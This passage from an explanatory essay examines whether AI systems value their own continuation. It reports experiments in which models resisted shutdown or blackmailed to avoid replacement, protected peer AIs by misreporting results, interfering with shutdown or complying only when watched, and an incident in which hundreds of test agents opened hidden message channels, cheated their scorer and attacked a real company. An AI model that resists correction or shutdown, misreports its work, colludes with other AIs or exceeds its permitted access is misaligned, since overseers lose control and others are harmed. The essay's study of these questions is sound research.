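Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to hand in answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In the second version, 89% of the non-compliant runs included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

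The last row comes closest to separating a terminal reason for staying on from an instrumental one. Before the problems are finished, a shutdown would stop the model from completing its task, so even an AI that gives itself no weight has a reason to avoid it. Once they are finished, that reason is gone, and any resistance would have to come from something like an own term. No resistance occurred in 1,000 runs, or in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini. The models could still have a small own term if they gave more weight to the instruction to shut down.

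BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published on its blog a one-week project that repeated part of Palisade's experiment on o4-mini. With Palisade's original setup, the model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it interfered in none of 100 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would matter for a system that received many shutdown requests.

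Palisade's stricter wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's own environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't report results for Grok 4, the model with the highest rates of resistance. One of Palisade's researchers later said that the two sides largely agreed. Palisade had never claimed that the models had a general survival motive, and it too thought that they were mostly trying to finish the task. The same researcher objected to treating the improved prompt as a solution, since a determined search will find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour. The effort needed to find resistance also matters, and Palisade found its first case on roughly the second thing it tried.

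A more basic reply is that Omohundro's chess robot would also resist shutdown in order to finish its task. On this view, if a model complies when its instructions are clearer, that shows only that it currently gives them more weight than the task. An AI that worked out in every new task that staying on was useful would be dangerous even without a lasting wish to survive. The defence is that an AI whose goals come from its instructions is much easier to control than one with goals of its own, because people can include a rule that shutdown always comes first. Both points hold for the arithmetic test. Which matters more in practice depends on whether such a rule still works in situations that the people who wrote it didn't foresee, and neither set of experiments tested that.

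The blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 research is harder to explain by an unfinished task. In one version, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the system replacing them had exactly the same objectives and performed better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. If they believed what they were told, concern for their assigned work gave them no reason to resist, since the successor would do it at least as well. In the town example, the AI with an indexical own term behaves the same way, refusing a successor of its own kind.

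But some of the models didn't believe the claim about the successor's objectives. One reasoned that nobody could verify it, and distrust of a successor is an instrumental reason to stay. Others called self-preservation critical or invented an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the setup.

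Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, adjusted a very small model's activations to try to change its choices between "keep running" and "stop". The adjustment changed "keep running" to "stop" in only four scenarios, and in each of them for only one of the two answer orders. All four concerned the model's own shutdown rather than another process's. Four cases are too few to show that the model treats itself differently from other processes, and Davaripour warns against reading a motive into a preference for "keep running".

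### Protecting another AI

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper from a team led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tests whether models also protect one another. In the tests, a model has a routine job, such as grading another AI's work or tidying files on a server. If it does the job properly, the other AI will be shut down or deleted. The model also learns how well the two have worked together.

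All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes went against their instructions in order to protect the other AI. They misreported its results, interfered with the shutdown process, complied only when they expected to be watched, or tried to move its files to safety. Rates of this behaviour reached 99% when the peer was cooperative, but models also protected uncooperative peers. Some models, particularly the Claude models, openly refused the task as unethical, and the researchers counted those refusals separately.

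Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the peer, which rules out the explanation that the models were following an order. It doesn't establish that they cared about the peer, since a story about a trusted colleague who faces deletion may lead a system trained on human writing to produce an ending in which the colleague is saved. A second Fortune article (2026) gives two of the several explanations Song's team considered: "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and something like solidarity between AIs.

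Solidarity with other AIs should lead models to protect a human colleague less than an AI one, while an aversion to harming others should lead them to protect both. Later in 2026, independent researchers tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, while keeping the history of cooperation the same. Across four models, the rates of protection for AI and human colleagues didn't differ significantly.

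This counts against loyalty to AIs as such. In the terms used for the town, the models behaved more as if any colleague counted as a beneficiary than as if only AIs did. The result is weaker evidence that the two rates are equal. The paper's main text reports 50 runs per condition, while its appendix reports 100. If both true rates were around 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points with 50 runs per condition, or nearly 14 with 100. A modest preference for AIs, or for humans, could therefore have gone unnoticed.

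The same researchers also repeated the core experiments on five of the original eight models. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to more cooperative peers. The rates were within 10 percentage points of the published ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Song's team also got results that differed from its own published ones when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup. Google may have changed the model in the meantime, in which case nobody can now reproduce the original figure.

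Other results make it hard to describe a model with a single number. More reasoning increased protection of peers in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the four kinds of misbehaviour totalled about the same at three stages of training (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points), but the mix changed. Attempts to move the peer's files fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while complying only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who tracked only the attempts to move files would have concluded that training was solving the problem.

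*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* also reports that models protected themselves more strongly when a peer was present. A fixed term for the model itself wouldn't explain this, because 10 points are worth the same whether or not a peer is there. The model might have an instrumental reason to protect itself more, if its own shutdown would also be bad for the peer. Alternatively, a scene with two AIs may read more like a story about survival. The replication doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because it covered only the protection of others.

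For a council that wants one AI to check another, the cause of an inspector's leniency may not matter much. Suppose an inspector AI reports that households get 1,000 points a day under the grid AI when they actually get 940. The council will then turn down the plain controller, which would bring in 1,005, and households will lose 65 points a day. This happens even if the inspector gives no weight to its own survival and would be just as lenient with a human engineer.

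### Dispositions and written objectives

None of these experiments includes an instruction to maximise a system score, with or without a term for the AI. Any weight a model gives itself or a peer comes from its training or from how it interprets the scenario. So a Self-Preservation Rate of 77% doesn't mean that an AI with a 10-point term for itself would refuse replacement 77% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 3.5% doesn't mean that it would ignore such a term in its instructions.

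The results do matter to designers who leave the AI's own benefit out of the score and then ask a language model to pursue that score, because the model may have dispositions that the score doesn't contain. Migliarini and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told the two Qwen3-30B models to put the company's utility above their personal interests, which amounts to telling a model that it isn't a beneficiary. The standard model's rate fell from 76.6% to 48.3%, and the reasoning model's from 33.2% to 27.4%. Telling the models outright to accept replacement lowered the rates to 32.1% and 3.2%.

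Instructions had a large effect on the standard model, but it still favoured its own role in almost half of the scenarios after being told to disregard its interests. It may have kept weighing those interests despite the instruction. Or it may have been arguing for the side it was assigned, in which case the instruction did not address the cause of the bias. Deleting the term that counts the AI itself from a written score could fail for the same reason.

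Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's disposition by training it to make the same choices as a simulated citizens' assembly. In their case study, this reduced political bias, including in new scenarios. A town council could in principle use the same method to set how much weight its AI gives itself, though the model might learn to give the right answers about its own worth without acting on them.

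The town example suggests a more direct test. Researchers could tell a model that the household points are 1,000 under the current AI and 1,005 under a plain controller, and instruct it to choose the option with the higher score. In half of the runs, the score would also include 10 points for any working AI. The model would play the current AI in some runs and an outside adviser in others. A model that followed the score would keep the AI only when the 10 points counted, whichever role it played. If it kept the AI without those points, but only when it played the AI, the model would have given the AI extra weight that wasn't in the score.

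## Deployed systems and developers' rules

Energy analysts, incident investigators and the companies that write rules for AI models all have to decide what belongs to an AI. Their records are only indirect evidence about an AI that maximises a written system score, because none of them describes such an AI.

### AI's electricity and what it might save

Whether AI looks good for the climate depends partly on whether analysts count the electricity it uses. According to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data centres' demand for electricity rose by 17% that year, while global demand rose by 3%. The trade publication Enlit World reports from the same research that demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50%.

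Meanwhile, the energy used per AI task fell by at least a factor of ten a year. If it fell to exactly a tenth while total use rose by half, people must have run 15 times as many tasks. The real multiple would differ, because people also took up new kinds of task that use more energy. A company that scored itself on energy per task could report a 90% improvement for a year in which it drew 50% more power from the grid.

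The central outlook in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) is still close to the agency's 2025 outlook, in which data centres use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Shortages of transformers, gas turbines, grid connections and computer memory limit how fast companies can build.

AI might also help people avoid emissions. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 if people apply it effectively in power, food and transport. The paper concludes that these savings would outweigh the extra emissions from powering data centres and AI.

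The arithmetic behind such a claim is:

*net saving = share of the potential that people achieve × potential saving − emissions from AI's electricity*

To see which term matters most, suppose data centres use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, from power stations that emit half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The total would be 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Both inputs are illustrative and do not come from Stern and colleagues.

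| What the account includes | Net saving, low estimate (billion tonnes) | Net saving, high estimate (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings only, all achieved | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| All savings, minus AI's electricity | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Half the savings, minus AI's electricity | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| A tenth of the savings, minus AI's electricity | −0.18 | 0.04 |

Counting AI's electricity reduces the estimated savings but doesn't outweigh them unless people achieve less than about 16% of the low estimate, or 9% of the high one. So the conclusion depends mostly on adoption. The savings are also less certain than the electricity use, because companies are already building the data centres, whereas the savings require grid operators to install new software and, in the case of food, people to change what they eat. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports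 an IEA finding that the energy sector is adopting these tools more slowly than data-centre demand is growing.

Stern and colleagues were cautious in counting the power used by all AI, not just by AI that works on cutting emissions, as LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* explains. But AI could also add to emissions by helping an oil company find new fields, or by making driving so cheap that people drive more. These emissions are the global counterpart of the cold homes in the town next door, and an account that subtracts only the emissions from electricity leaves them out.

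A positive total also doesn't justify every use of AI included in it. If the climate applications need 5% of the electricity, the other 95% could add nothing to the savings and the total would still be positive. Anyone deciding whether to build another data centre needs to know what that data centre would change.

Economists and energy analysts drew these boundaries, and no AI was trying to maximise the result. If an AI were, the table's first row would be a dangerous score, because that row stays the same no matter how much electricity the AI uses.

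### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to complete its tasks in isolation from the others. Some agents that got stuck found they could leave messages in a shared software service and began helping one another cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

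These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. The models were being tested with some safeguards switched off, but the company they affected was real. OpenAI later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

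It is hard to say which system in the incident was "the AI". About 95% of the attackers ran on a single internal research model, so if an AI is its weights, nearly all of them were one AI. But that AI would also include every instance that never found the messages. If an AI is a running process, there were about 700 attackers, most of which did too little to explain the outcome. Causal descent doesn't help much either, because OpenAI launched the agents and they recruited one another. A shared objective comes closest to identifying a single system, since the agents with impossible tasks were all trying to get past the same automated scorer. Even so, METR found that agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks.

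A difference reward also couldn't be used to divide the harm among the agents here. Suppose the attack does 1,000 points of harm, and would have done the same harm with any one of the 700 agents missing. Removing one agent changes nothing, so each agent's difference reward is zero, although together they caused all of the harm. Zero is correct in the sense that no single agent could have prevented the harm by staying out.

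Limits on individual agents fail for a similar reason. A cap on one instance's budget does little to limit a project that the next instance can continue. The agent that set up the main message board concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second took over the research, calling the first its predecessor. The second agent was a successor by role, but the first hadn't built or chosen it.

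The successor then became a coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that agents who received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. It was influential, but other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so an investigator looking for one mastermind and its subagents would have missed most of what happened.

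### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Several left small programs that would report how the scorer worked after the agents themselves had stopped running. An agent that cared only about its own test result would gain nothing from doing this.

Most of the sacrifices required the agents to give up very little, so they are weak evidence that the agents were maximising a score for the whole group. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would destroy that chance while raising 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. The agent would refuse if it counted only its own result, but agree if it counted everyone's, because the group would gain three expected passes and lose 0.02. If its own chance were zero, however, an agent that counted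 only its own result would lose nothing by helping, and might help just because it was asked.

Many volunteers were in roughly that situation. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and many agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated and then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another removed its reporting program minutes before submitting its answer because it had decided that the risk to its own task outweighed the value to the group. These agents seem to have given some weight to both the group and their own tasks, but the transcripts don't show how much they gave to each.

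Agents sometimes described such experiments in terms of death, but they risked losing only one run and its test result. The model's weights and many other copies would be unaffected.

METR also had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
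| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

None of these categories is survival. The agents sought information and access to help themselves or their peers pass the test, and this instrumental reason explains what they did without a terminal one. OpenAI emphasises the search for ready-made solutions more than METR does, but it also describes agents trying to pass a test.

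METR didn't check these classifications in detail. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). About 5% of the attackers were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR didn't notice the model lying, but couldn't rule it out. This is an awkward way to investigate models, given the evidence that they sometimes protect their peers, though METR says that nobody could have read so much material by hand in the time available.

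### What OpenAI had to switch off

OpenAI had already taken the shared service offline in early July, after agents gained control of it, and replaced it with a fresh copy that contained none of their messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found another way to leave messages.

OpenAI thinks the habit came from training. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, but in rare cases they learned to improvise their own channels, and training then reinforced this. The internal model was also in training while an earlier message board existed. Stopping the runs and wiping the messages therefore left the tendency in the weights, and any new copy could start again.

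METR saw a related effect among the agents themselves, with practices as well as dispositions outliving the instances that began them. The agents invented a way to sign messages so that others could check who sent them. A later set of agents, which arrived after the period METR studied, found the message board and adopted the method.

After OpenAI connected the July activity to Hugging Face, it used a wider definition of what to stop. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of internal models, and had locked away the weights. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also stopped training and running models derived from the one responsible. This definition is close to causal descent, applied to the model rather than to an instance, but it leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model that was also involved and remained in use.

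### What OpenAI tells its models to want

Developers can also try to settle in advance what their models may pursue. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI aims to deploy models that help developers and users, prevent those models from causing serious harm, and protect its own legal and public standing. These aims serve its mission to benefit all of humanity. The interests listed include OpenAI's own but not those of its models.

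The rule Hao and Ho noted, against pursuing self-preservation or resources as ends in themselves, wouldn't have stopped the July agents, because they collected passwords and took control of other people's computers as a means of passing a test.

Other rules in the same document fit the case better. OpenAI requires an agent that acts on its own to stay within an agreed scope. The scope limits side effects, such as time and money spent, and includes a point at which the agent must stop. This rule treats the AI's own activity as something to limit, without giving the AI any stake in continuing. Messages that reach a model through its tools have no authority by default, so a request from another agent on a message board shouldn't count as an order. Many of the July agents joined the attack even though they knew it was outside their instructions.

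OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that even its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What Anthropic tells its models to want

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether written principles could change what a model says about its own survival. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on human feedback can remove openly harmful replies and still leave a model that says it wants to preserve itself or gain power. The researchers replaced the human judgements with those of an AI that followed written principles. Principles aimed at such statements largely prevented them.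 In the largest models, a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", also produced assistants that stated no interest in power or similar motives, though more detailed lists gave better control over particular harms.

The single principle is about benefiting humanity and doesn't mention the AI's survival, so the models must have generalised from it. They may have inferred that an AI devoted to humanity wouldn't put its own survival first, or they may only have learned to talk like such an AI. The study measured only the models' responses, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

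Anthropic's current approach gives much more weight to the model's possible interests. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, the company says it is uncertain whether Claude has moral status, but that it cares about any wellbeing Claude may have. It encourages Claude to think afresh about memory and continuity instead of assuming that human fears about death apply to it. It also asks Claude not to copy itself out of human control or undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down, though Claude may object through legitimate channels.

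Claude's welfare matters to Anthropic's decisions but doesn't entitle Claude to resist them. Anthropic's justification is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. That argument applies whether or not the model has welfare, but if it does, there is still an ethical objection to asking it not to resist.

The constitution also covers other instances. Claude should not join other AIs, including its own copies, in unsafe behaviour, and if asked to monitor its copies or successors, it should do so without special leniency. When it helps develop another model, it should follow the instructions it is given and not try to preserve its own traits. When it directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and it treats what they send back as information, not as orders. These rules address several of the gaps that a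 rule about one instance would leave. If the July agents had followed similar rules, they would not have taken assignments from the message board.

### Keeping retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models used significantly inside the company from then on. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, but the company doesn't promise to act on them.

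One of its reasons is safety. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hoped to give models less cause for concern. The company also cited users' attachment to particular models, the research value of old models, and the possibility that models have welfare.

How much storing its weights would reassure an AI depends on what the term for itself in its objective rewards, as with retiring the town's AI to an isolated computer. If its weights were stored, the town's AI would accept the plain controller if it earned its 10 points for as long as the weights existed, but would still refuse if it earned them only while it ran. Stored weights would at least allow the model to be run again, which deletion would not.

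Under this arrangement, the people who run Anthropic look after the model's interests, and the model doesn't have to protect its interests by holding on to its job. But the model can't enforce the promise. Anthropic decides when to retire a model, which preferences to honour and how long to pay for storage beyond the minimum, so its commercial interests are part of every decision it makes for the model.
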